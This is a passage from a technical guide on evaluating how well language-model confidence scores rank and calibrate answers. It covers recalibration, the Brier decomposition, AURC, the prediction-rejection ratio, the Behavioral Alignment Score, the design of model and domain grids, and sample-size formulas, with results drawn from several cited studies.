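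Users of a text-only interface can't run a probe, so Xi and colleagues also used theirs to train the model to state its confidence. They sampled responses to TriviaQA questions, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base version of the same model on the edited responses. The new model's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.113 on the three other factual datasets, down from 0.542. The budget sheet for this method needs two access entries, hidden states for the developer and text for the user. The new model also gives different answers from the original, so a comparison has to treat it as a new target model.

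### When in-domain scores are the right ones

In-domain scores are the right ones for a user who will run the same model with the same prompt on the same kind of question and can label some of those questions. An example is a company that has graded 3,000 answers from its support system and wants to screen next month's. The company should still hold out the most recent answers as the test set, because a random split would hide any change over time.

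In-domain scores can rank methods wrongly for a user who has new kinds of questions and no labels. Xi and colleagues also tested a logistic regression on four simple signals: response length, stated confidence, number of hesitations and token probability. The table again shows results for Qwen3-14B, with averages over the three other factual sets on the right.

| Method | Fitted on labels | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
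|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | No | 0.825 | 0.178 | 0.715 | 0.542 |
| Recalibrated stated confidence | Yes | 0.825 | 0.013 | 0.714 | 0.274 |
| Regression on four signals | Yes | 0.858 | 0.042 | 0.697 | 0.332 |
| Hidden-state probe | Yes | 0.948 | 0.015 | 0.81 | 0.06 |

The regression beat the plain stated confidence on TriviaQA but ranked answers slightly worse on the other sets. Recalibration made the stated confidence as well calibrated as the probe on TriviaQA, but on the other sets the recalibrated confidence had more than four times the probe's ECE. The probe still performed best in this study, but its AUROC also fell by about 0.13.

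A results table should therefore name the training set of every fitted method and give its in-domain and transfer scores in separate columns. Methods that use no labels need both columns too, because a new dataset can be harder for every method. The AUROC of stated confidence, for example, fell from 0.825 to 0.715 on the new dataset.

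## Measuring ranking and calibration on one scale

When a model writes "90%", it states a probability that its answer is right, which we can check against its accuracy. Most other raw scores, such as sequence probability or entropy, don't estimate the probability that the answer is right.

Comparing confidence estimators on raw expected calibration error (ECE) is unfair. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of giving the right year and can word that answer in four equally likely ways. Each wording has a probability of 0.2, so the sequence probability is 0.6 below the accuracy on such questions. This gap comes from the choice of words and doesn't measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

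Raw ECE is still worth reporting for verbalized confidence, because a user may read the stated number and act on it. But it needs its own column, filled in only for methods whose raw output is meant as a probability of correctness.

### Recalibrating every method on the same labels

To compare all methods on calibration, the evaluator first turns every score into a probability in the same way:

1. Compute each method's AUROC from its raw scores.
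2. Set aside one set of labelled answers, say 500, that no method has used for training or tuning.
3. Fit the same kind of map from score to probability for every method, including those that already produce probabilities.
4. Freeze the maps, apply them to the test answers, and report the Brier score and ECE.
5. Add a baseline that gives every test answer the same score, namely the model's accuracy on the 500.

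Every budget sheet then lists 500 labels for recalibration. A probe's sheet also lists its training labels, so the label budgets still differ.

A common choice of map is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers *a* and *b*:

$$\hat p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

Here *s* is the raw score and σ is the same sigmoid function that a probe uses. If a score rises with doubt, as entropy does, the fitted *a* is negative, so higher scores map to lower probabilities. Isotonic regression is more flexible, but it can create ties by giving neighbouring scores the same probability. This is one reason to compute AUROC before recalibrating.

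Vashurin and colleagues compared several maps from scores to confidence values. Binning the scores can change the order of the answers, so they also tried a version of isotonic regression that preserves it. Both gave much better calibration than simple rescaling for almost every method, and the isotonic version left ranking quality about the same.

Recalibration may need few labels. *BAS* fitted isotonic regression to the stated confidence of gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA, where the raw ECE was 64%. The ECE fell to 24% with 10 labels, to 14% with 25, and to between 6% and 9% with 50 to 1,000. This is an easy case, however, because the model answered only about 12% of the questions correctly, and a map that gives every answer a low score already fits well.

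The evaluator should compute ECE separately within each dataset. Suppose a model is right on 90% of one dataset and 50% of another of equal size, and its confidence is always 95%. A calibration map fitted on both datasets together turns every 95% into 70%. The pooled ECE is then zero, but the confidence is off by 20 percentage points on each dataset.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this pattern in real data. For each confidence signal from three commercial models, they fitted one map across all their datasets. Pooled ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but ECE within datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18, and someone who runs a single kind of task would get the larger error.

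### The Brier score and its three parts

With *y* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula for the Brier score is

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score rewards an estimator for separating right answers from wrong ones as well as for being calibrated. Allan Murphy showed in 1973, in work on weather forecasts, how to split it into three parts. Group the answers by score, and let group *k* have *n*<sub>k</sub> answers, a score of *s*<sub>k</sub> and an accuracy of *ȳ*<sub>k</sub>. With *ȳ* as the overall accuracy,

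$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(s_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability, despite its name, is an error. It measures the gap between score and accuracy, much as ECE does, but squares it. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the groups differs from the overall accuracy, so a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and no estimator can change it. (The split is exact when all answers in a group have the same score. With bins it is approximate.)

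For example, three estimators might score the same ten answers, five right and five wrong. The constant estimator gives every answer 0.5. The wide-gap estimator gives right answers 0.95 and wrong ones 0.65. The narrow-gap estimator gives right answers 0.98 and wrong ones 0.85.

| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Brier after ideal recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
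| Constant | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wide gap | 0.35 | 1 | 0.2125 | 0.25 | 0.2125 | 0 |
| Narrow gap | 0.435 | 1 | 0.361 | 0.25 | 0.361 | 0 |

The constant has the best ECE of the three. The wide-gap estimator has a better Brier score than the constant, but the narrow-gap estimator has the worst, even though it also ranks every answer correctly. Recalibration maps the scores of both gap estimators to 1 and 0, which removes all their error. The constant has no resolution, so recalibration can't improve it.

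Like raw ECE, raw Brier scores can therefore be unfair to a method that ranks well, so the evaluator should compare Brier scores after the common recalibration.

Brier scores also don't compare across target models. A model that is right on 95% of questions has an uncertainty of 0.0475, so even a constant score does well there. Dividing by the uncertainty gives a skill score,

$$\mathrm{skill} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Brier}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}$$

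which is 0 for a constant equal to the model's accuracy and 1 for a perfect estimator. The trivia-trained probe from Xi and colleagues, which did worse than a constant on SimpleQA-Verified, has a skill of about −0.23 there.

### AURC and the prediction-rejection ratio

Many users want to show the most confident answers and withhold the rest. The risk–coverage curve describes how well a score supports this. Coverage is the share of answers they show, starting with the most confident, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. AURC, the area under this curve, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

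Like AUROC, AURC depends only on the order of the scores, but it gives much more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. The next table shows four ways to order the ten answers, from most to least confident, with R for right and W for wrong.

| Order | AUROC | AURC | Prediction-rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R R R R R W W W W W | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| R R R R W W W W W R | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
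| W R R R R R W W W W | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Random, on average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Each of the two middle orders has one answer badly out of place. A right answer at the bottom does the user little harm, since it is only withheld unnecessarily, but a wrong answer at the top counts as an error at every level of coverage. AUROC is the same for both orders, while AURC is much worse for the order with the wrong answer at the top.

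AURC can't compare target models of different accuracy, because even a perfect order has some risk once it reaches the wrong answers. With nine right answers out of ten, a random order has an average AURC of 0.10, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.18 of the perfect order above. *BAS* reports that GPT-4o's stated confidence has an AURC of 0.76 on SimpleQA and 0.05 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Most of that difference comes from the model's error rates, which are 79% on SimpleQA and 9% on MedQA. A random order would have scored about 0.79 on SimpleQA, so the stated confidence hardly helped there.

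The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for this by comparing each estimator with a random order and a perfect one. Vashurin and colleagues discard the least confident answers step by step and plot the average quality of those that remain. With AUC for the area under that curve,

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{estimator}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{perfect}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

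A random order scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one worse than random scores below 0. When quality is either right or wrong, the area is 1 minus AURC. In the third row of the table, the area is 0.594 for the estimator, 0.5 for a random order and 0.823 for a perfect one, so the score is (0.594 − 0.5)/(0.823 − 0.5), or 0.29.

PRR also works with partial credit. A summary or translation can have a quality of 0.6, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a threshold above which it counts as right. Such thresholds can change which estimator wins, as Liu and colleagues found with a judge's scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) also uses PRR as its evaluation measure. But if a model makes very few mistakes, the perfect and random areas are close together, and one misplaced answer can change the ratio a lot.

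### Why AUPRC doesn't compare across models

Another common measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. The evaluator chooses one class as positive, often the wrong answers. In that case, the evaluator flags the answers that the estimator trusts least. Precision is then the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged.

Chance AUPRC equals the share of positives, which here are the wrong answers. If an estimator flags answers at random, the flagged ones contain on average the same share of wrong answers as the whole set, however many it flags. A random score therefore gets an AUPRC of about 0.2 on a model that is wrong 20% of the time and about 0.6 on one that is wrong 60% of the time.

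Vashurin and colleagues report both measures for individual claims in biographies that language models wrote, treating unsupported claims as the positive class. One of their methods is claim-conditioned probability, a token score designed to exclude uncertainty about wording.

| Method and target model | Unsupported claims | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability, Mistral 7B in English | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.46 |
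| Claim-conditioned probability, Vikhr 7B in Russian | 58.6% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Perplexity, Vikhr 7B in Russian | 58.6% | 0.48 | 0.63 |

On the Russian model, perplexity has an AUROC slightly below chance, and its AUPRC of 0.63 is only a little above the 0.59 that random flagging would give. Yet by AUPRC, it looks far better than claim-conditioned probability on the English model.

Rescaling AUPRC so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1 only partly solves the problem. Claim-conditioned probability would then score 0.32 in English and 0.52 in Russian, even though its AUROC is higher in English. AUPRC can compare methods within one cell, where the share of positives is the same for all of them. A table that uses AUPRC should report that share and name the positive class.

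### Three kinds of score on 842 matched questions

ECE and the Brier score can favour different methods, as they did in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026). The paper compared stated confidence, a hidden-state probe and agreement among ten samples on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Four were instruction-tuned, and the fifth was the base version of the largest model.

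The questions came from six sets: questions about popular and obscure entities from PopQA, short factual questions from SimpleQA, school mathematics from GSM8K, and easy and hard problems from MATH. This makes 30 cells, each with 300 questions for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for testing.

Ghosh and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and pass rules before running the study. They also set four gates that the measurements had to pass:

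| Gate | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grading | People agree with the automatic graders on at least 95% of 200 answers | 97.5%; all five errors were correct mathematics answers marked wrong |
| Stated confidence | Rank correlations of at least 0.60 between three ways of asking | Failed, with 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07 |
| Probe | AUROC of at least 0.65 at some layer, better than with shuffled labels or a classifier on the question text, and near chance before the first layer | 22 cells passed with five depths tested, 24 in a later run with 21 |
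| Base and tuned model | Matched questions with a usable stated confidence from both | None, because the base model used essentially two labels |

The three ways of asking were a number from 0 to 100, a choice of five labels such as "FAIRLY_CONFIDENT", and a choice between answering and passing. When the model could pass, a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering had a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. On the 0–100 scale, 87% of replies were 90 or higher, but in 27% of those cases the model passed when it had the choice.

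For the main comparison, Ghosh and colleagues used the five labels, each with a fixed probability. They used the 842 test questions, from ten cells, that had all three scores. The models answered 28% of them correctly.

| Score | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | **0.0366** | **0.0326** | **0.0017** | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
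| Hidden-state probe | 0.0500 | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.0704 | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | **0.0637** | **0.1465** |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score, while agreement has the worst ECE and the best Brier score. The uncertainty term is 0.2023 for all three estimators, so the differences in Brier score come from reliability and resolution. Agreement is about 0.006 worse than stated confidence on reliability but 0.032 better on resolution. In nine of the ten cells, recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so it stayed fairly close to the model's average accuracy, much like the constant estimator.

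The ECE comparison also depends on the number of bins. The probe's ECE is clearly worse than that of stated confidence with 15 bins, but almost equal to it with 10.

Ghosh and colleagues predicted that agreement would have the lowest ECE, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. On all available test questions, the ECEs were 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence, and the interval for the largest difference included zero, so the prediction failed. The matched set is more informative because these ECEs were computed on different questions for each score.

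The matched comparison is also limited because the scores appear to have been recalibrated separately within each cell. This adds information about each cell's difficulty to all three methods' scores, and pooling the cells counts that information as resolution. Before recalibration, stated confidence and the probe had a rank correlation of only 0.09 over the test questions. Afterwards it was 0.83, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between cells. Computing resolution within each cell would show how much each method contributes on individual questions, although 100 test questions per cell is few for that.

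The probe was also at a disadvantage because Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict whether the ten samples would disagree more than usual for that cell, rather than whether the answer was right, and it read only the prompt. A probe trained on correctness that reads the finished answer might do considerably better. However, the matched set excludes the cells where the probe failed its gate, which may make the probe look better than it is.

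On factual questions, these probes could predict disagreement an average of 7% of the way through the model, compared with 28% on mathematics. But in nine of the eleven factual cells, a classifier that used only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that early layer. These figures come from a follow-up run with 21 depths, designed after the results of the planned five-depth test were in.

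All five models belong to one family, only a third of the cells contribute to the matched set, and Ghosh and colleagues give no intervals for the Brier scores. The 0.006 gap between agreement and the probe is therefore weak evidence, particularly since agreement took about ten times the computation. Both differ more from stated confidence, but that gap depends on one way of asking the model for its confidence, and the different ways of asking in the study barely agreed with each other.

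### Probes before and after recalibration

Shi and colleagues show how much common recalibration can change the apparent value of a probe. They mainly studied whether people and AI systems could correct each other's mistakes on safety-related tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. They needed confidence scores for the AI to decide whose answer to use.

For Qwen3.5-9B, a linear probe and a small neural network were trained to predict correctness from the hidden state at the end of the answer. The table compares them with four scores computed from the model's output, before and after Platt scaling. "Computed confidence" in the table appears to be one minus the entropy of the sampled answers.

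| Score | ECE, raw | ECE, recalibrated | Brier, raw | Brier, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | **0.198** | **0.184** |
| Neural-network probe | **0.125** | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | **0.016** | 0.255 | 0.187 |
| Entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |

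On raw Brier scores, both probes beat every output-based score, and the linear probe leads the best output-based score by 0.024. After recalibration, the linear probe leads computed confidence by 0.003, and the neural network probe falls behind both computed confidence and entropy. Recalibration also moves the probes from first and third place on ECE to fifth and sixth.

Much of the probes' raw lead therefore came from the labels used to train them. Training on right and wrong answers already pushes a probe's output towards the correct probabilities, while the other scores used no labels. The two entropy-based rows show most clearly that raw ECE is misleading. If computed confidence is one minus entropy, the two scores contain the same information, yet their raw ECEs are 0.250 and 0.629. After recalibration they are nearly equal.

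The linear probe has the best Brier score and the worst ECE, which suggests that it separates right from wrong answers slightly better than the other estimators. But its Brier score leads by only 0.003, with no confidence interval, so the difference may be noise. These ECEs also don't show good calibration on each task, since Shi and colleagues found much larger calibration errors within individual datasets for the commercial models.

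Better calibration also did little to improve the choice between a person's answer and a model's. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, recalibration and human-model pairing, the combined system averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the person and the model, even when the best rule for each combination was picked using the test results. Choosing a correct answer whenever either source had one would have gained more than ten points overall. The commercial models' stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.73 and 0.68, and recalibration can't add ranking information that a score lacks.

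### Scoring the decision to answer or abstain

The Brier score treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, but their consequences are very different for a medical system that may decline to answer. *BAS* introduces the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which accounts for this difference.

It starts with a user who sets a risk threshold *t* between 0 and 1 and sees an answer only if its confidence is at least *t*. A right answer that is shown scores 1, a withheld answer scores 0, and a wrong answer that is shown loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. Showing an answer scores at least as well on average as withholding it exactly when the answer's true chance of being right is at least *t*.

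BAS averages the result over all thresholds. An answer with confidence *s* counts for every threshold up to *s*, so its contribution is an integral from 0 to *s*:

$$U(s) = \begin{cases}\displaystyle\int_0^s 1\,dt = s & \text{if the answer is right}\\[2ex] \displaystyle\int_0^s -\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s+\ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected contribution is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*). Its derivative is 1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *s*), which is zero only at *s* = *p*. Reporting the true probability therefore gives the best expected score, as with the Brier score.

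The three estimators from the earlier example show what the average combines. Each middle column gives the average payoff per question for a user with one fixed threshold.

| Estimator | *t* = 0.6 | *t* = 0.7 | *t* = 0.9 | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Wide gap (0.95 and 0.65) | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Narrow gap (0.98 and 0.85) | −0.25 | −0.67 | 0.50 | −0.03 |

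A user with a threshold of 0.9 should be equally happy with either gap estimator, since both show the five right answers and withhold the rest. BAS scores the wide-gap estimator higher because the narrow-gap one does badly for users with thresholds between 0.65 and 0.85.

BAS can distinguish models that score almost the same on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had ECEs of 68% and 69% and AURCs of 0.75 and 0.74. Their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama's was lower because it gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

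The size of that difference depends partly on where confidence is capped. The logarithm is infinite at a confidence of 1, so the paper caps confidence at 0.9999. The penalty for a wrong answer is then 8.2 at 100% confidence, compared with 3.6 at 99%. With a cap of 0.999999, the penalty at 100% would be 12.8. Models often output a confidence of exactly 100%, so an evaluator should publish the cap and check whether a different cap changes the ranking.

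Underconfidence, by contrast, lowers BAS only slightly. A system that assigns a confidence of 0 to every answer always abstains, which gives a BAS of 0. All twelve models in the paper scored below 0 on SimpleQA. Recalibration on 1,000 labels raised five of them from between −3.86 and −0.66 to between 0.00 and 0.03. But using each model's accuracy as its confidence for every answer would score between about 0.004 and 0.021 by the same formula. The recalibrated confidence was thus no longer harmful, but it was hardly more useful than a constant.

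A comparison across access levels should compute BAS after the common recalibration, for the same reason as the Brier score. BAS suits a system that can decline to answer, when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer and users accept different amounts of risk. If high thresholds matter most, the evaluator can give them more weight in the average, and reporting an honest probability is still the best strategy. A user who knows how harmful a mistake would be should compute the payoff at the corresponding threshold instead of the average. For someone who only wants to send the least certain tenth of answers to a reviewer, the simplest measure is the share of those answers that are wrong.

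## Choosing models and domains and testing the differences

The estimator that does best for one target model on one dataset is often beaten when the model or dataset changes, as Wang and Zhang found for black-box methods. A general claim therefore needs results from a grid of models and datasets. The evaluator should fix the grid before seeing any scores, because dropping an inconvenient combination afterwards can change which estimator ranks first.

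### What each pair of models isolates

A practical grid starts with one small and one large instruction-tuned model from each of four developers. Testing these eight models on four datasets gives 32 cells. The evaluator can then add a few models that each differ from one of the eight in a single property, which takes much less work than testing every combination of properties.

| Contrast | Example | What it tests | What else changes |
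|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B | Scale, under similar training | Accuracy, and with it the kind of errors that remain |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen3-14B, base and tuned | Training after the base stage | How well the model follows the prompt |
| Reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | The effect of the reasoning text | Accuracy, length and computation |
| Architecture | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | Dense against mixture-of-experts | The training run and the parameters used per token |
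| Developer | Qwen3-32B and a Mistral model of similar size | Whether a result holds elsewhere | Almost everything |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion.

### Eighty models on one benchmark

The largest test of these contrasts is *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice exam questions with up to ten options each. They used a single prompt to ask for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedging words such as "probably" where the model was unsure.

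They scored each response by its stated number, by its length-normalized token probability, and by how sure Llama 4 Maverick judged it to sound with the number removed. All three scores describe the same answer, so the comparison follows the alignment rule.

On average over all models, the hedging score did best, by roughly 10% on both AUROC and ECE. But the per-model results give a different picture for different groups. These are average AUROCs:

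| Models | Number | Stated number | Token score | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 8 | 0.67 | 0.65 | **0.74** |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 8 | 0.73 | **0.78** | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.69 | **0.75** |
| Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | **0.73** |
| Grok 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.66 | **0.76** |

For the Qwen3 models, turning on reasoning moved the token score from last place to first. Hedging's lead over the stated number also disappeared for several strong models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Grok 3 and o3-mini.

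The hedging score had an advantage over the other two. A large model produced it after reading the question and the explanation, so it may have reflected mistakes as well as hedges. Tao and colleagues found that it was low for replies that ignored the instructions, which were often wrong. This probably explains why the hedging AUROC was higher for Qwen3-0.6B (0.76) than for Qwen3-32B (0.71). They also dropped an average of 17% of responses because they couldn't extract an answer or a score.

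Two of the paper's claims about the contrasts are stronger than its tables support. It concludes that instruction tuning improves calibration and ranking for all three methods. In the tables, tuning raised the token score's AUROC in five of six Qwen3 pairs but worsened its ECE in all six, for example from 0.324 to 0.418 for the 4B model. The paper also reports that the mixture-of-experts model in the table of contrasts had consistently better hedging scores than its dense counterpart. Its AUROC was higher with reasoning both off and on, but its ECE was worse with reasoning off (0.243 against 0.218). A single pair also can't separate the effect of architecture from other differences between the two training runs.

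An extra experiment on Qwen3 shows why a grid needs two model sizes per family. With reasoning off, agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.63 for the 0.6B model, compared with 0.76 for hedging. For the 32B model, agreement had an AUROC of 0.82 and hedging 0.71. Testing only one of these models would have led researchers to choose the worse method for the other.

The study's main limitation is that all its evidence comes from one benchmark, where every answer is a letter. Token scores can behave differently on free text.

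### Why five sizes of one family don't count as five models

Tao and colleagues' results include 33 versions of Qwen, so an average over all models gives one developer about 40% of the weight. Models in a family share training data, a tokenizer and a tuning recipe, so a quirk in any of these can appear in models of every size.

If the results from *m* models have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average carries as much information as this many independent models:

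$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Five sizes from one model family whose results have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent models. Testing a second size still helps show how a result changes with scale, but it adds little evidence that the result holds for other developers' models.

An evaluator should group models by their base model as well as by the company that released them, because models with different names can share a base. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on clinical questions. Seven are Llama models or derive from one, including two biomedical models and DeepSeek-R1 70B.

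### What to adapt to each model

Identical code can treat two models differently, so a fair test has to change some details from model to model.

| Part of the test | Adapt to the model | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The chat template | The wording of the request and any worked examples |
| Answer tokens | Their positions under that model's tokenizer | The rule for which part of the text counts as the answer |
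| Probe layer | The layer number | The relative depths tried and the rule for choosing one |
| Reasoning | The switch and the markers around the reasoning | The length limit and the point where each score is read |
| Everything else | Nothing | Questions, grader, labels, number of samples, tuning budget |

When choosing which layer a probe reads, it is fairer to try the same ten relative depths in both models than to try every layer. Trying every layer would give an 80-layer model 2.5 times as many attempts as a 32-layer model. A relative depth of 60%, for example, means layer 19 in the 32-layer model and layer 48 in the 80-layer model.

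A base model has no chat template and usually needs worked examples to produce a usable answer. The tuned version should get the same examples, or the comparison will mix the effect of tuning with the effect of the examples.

For reasoning models, the evaluator also has to decide which tokens a token score covers. Testoni and Calixto used only the final answer, because preliminary tests showed that including the reasoning made the scores less reliable. An average over a thousand reasoning tokens and a five-token answer would mostly reflect the reasoning. The limit on response length also has to be high enough for the model to reach an answer. In Tao and colleagues' study, some reasoning models reached the limit before they gave an answer, and those responses were left out.

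Sampling temperature is harder to standardize because developers recommend different values. When Testoni and Calixto raised it from 0.6 to 1, most models changed little, but DeepSeek-R1 70B became less accurate and less well calibrated. To test whether the choice matters, evaluators can run the main comparison with all models at the same temperature, then repeat it with each model at its developer's recommended setting.

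### Domains with different kinds of error

A comparison is better when its datasets vary in both the form of the answer and the reason models get it wrong. Four datasets of trivia questions would mostly test the same kind of mistake.

| Domain | Typical source of error | Why it belongs in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Short facts | The model never learned the fact, or learned it wrong | Cheap to grade, and comparable with most published work |
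| Multi-step mathematics | One slip in a long chain of steps | Separate attempts can fail in different places |
| Specialist knowledge | Gaps that vary from one subfield to another | An average can hide a subfield where the estimator fails |
| Long answers | A mixture of true and false claims | One score per answer may be too coarse, so claims need their own scores |

Estimators can rank differently even on two sets of short factual questions. Xia and colleagues tested ten estimators on 11 models from five families. The four datasets included SciQ, where the models were most accurate, and PopQA, where accuracy was nearly 50 percentage points lower. The table gives averages over the models for five of the estimators.

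| Estimator | AUROC, SciQ | AUROC, PopQA | Sensitivity, SciQ | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.18 | **0.25** |
| Probe on the question | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe on the answer | **0.75** | **0.88** | **0.21** | 0.10 |

P(True) does better than sequence probability on SciQ and worse on PopQA. Sequence probability leads verbalized confidence by 0.04 on one dataset and 0.18 on the other.

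Sensitivity measures whether a confidence score changes when the meaning of the answer does. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They then compared the confidence gap between the largest and smallest groups with the typical gap inside the largest group. The probe that uses only the question has zero sensitivity because its score doesn't depend on the answer, yet its AUROC on PopQA is 0.82.

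In a simulation where question difficulty varies evenly from certain success to certain failure, a score based only on difficulty, with no information about the answer, reaches an AUROC of 0.83. Pooling an easy dataset with a hard one creates the same effect, since any score that distinguishes the datasets will rank answers fairly well. Evaluators should therefore compute AUROC within each dataset and then average the results.

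High sensitivity isn't always good. In the simulation, a score that assigned zeros and ones at random had a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as P(True) on SciQ. The two differed in stability, which is higher when answers with the same meaning get similar scores. Stability was 0.97 for P(True) and 0.72 for the random score. No estimator led on all the measures. The study left out sampling methods because the new measures need several samples, and all its questions were in English.

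Results within a specialist field can vary in ways that a single average hides. Testoni and Calixto used 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties, sorted into six types such as diagnosis and treatment. Semantic entropy over ten samples was the best method overall, but its ranking and calibration varied with specialty and question type. On questions about procedures, a biomedical Llama model had the highest accuracy but the worst calibration and AUROC of the models they compared.

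Subject labels are a crude guide to the source of error. Tao and colleagues found that hedging had an AUROC more than 10% higher on "reasoning" subjects than on "knowledge" subjects, but they put biology and health in the reasoning group. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) also uses MMLU-Pro and has a judge model estimate how much reasoning each question needs, but notes that these estimates are imprecise. Reading a sample of wrong answers would help check either approach.

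### Cells that can mislead

When a model answers almost every question correctly, an estimator has few errors to detect. According to RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, both open and closed models scored about 96% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by late 2024. At that accuracy, a thousand questions give only about 40 wrong answers. Using a harder dataset is better than removing questions that the model got right, because removing them gives each model a different test.

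Very low accuracy on multiple-choice tests causes a different problem, because many of the right answers are lucky guesses. All ten models in the clinical study scored between 27% and 35% on speech and language pathology, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Suppose a model scores 33% because it knows 11% of the answers and guesses the rest. About two thirds of its right answers are then lucky guesses. Even a perfect detector of what the model knows would have an AUROC of only 0.67, since it can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. The evaluator should fix a rule in advance for marking such cells as uninformative.

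Contamination means that test questions or their answers were in the training data. The model then answers some questions correctly from memory, usually with high token probabilities, which can make a score based on those probabilities look better than it would on new questions. The evaluator can include questions written after the newest model's training data ends, or change the names and numbers in old ones. If accuracy falls sharply on the changed versions and the ranking of estimators also changes, the original result should not count.

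Accuracy also complicates comparisons between models. Testoni and Calixto report that the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had the highest AUROC for semantic entropy but some of the worst calibration. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it had the best AUROC but answered only 51% of the questions correctly. A weak model's errors include many plain guesses, which are easy to detect, whereas a strong model's few errors tend to be harder to detect. The small model's lead also disappeared in a repeat at temperature 1, where it came third with an AUROC of 0.868, behind DeepSeek-R1 70B (0.898) and Llama 3.1 70B (0.873).

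To compare two estimators, the evaluator should take the difference between their scores within each model-domain cell and average the differences. Both estimators are then scored on the same errors, whatever the model's accuracy. The table should still show every model's accuracy, so that readers can see whether an estimator's lead depends on it.

### How many answers a cell needs

The precision of an AUROC depends on the number of right answers *n*<sub>R</sub> and the number of wrong ones *n*<sub>W</sub>. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation in 1982. For a true AUROC of *A*,

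$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_R-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_W-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_R\,n_W}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

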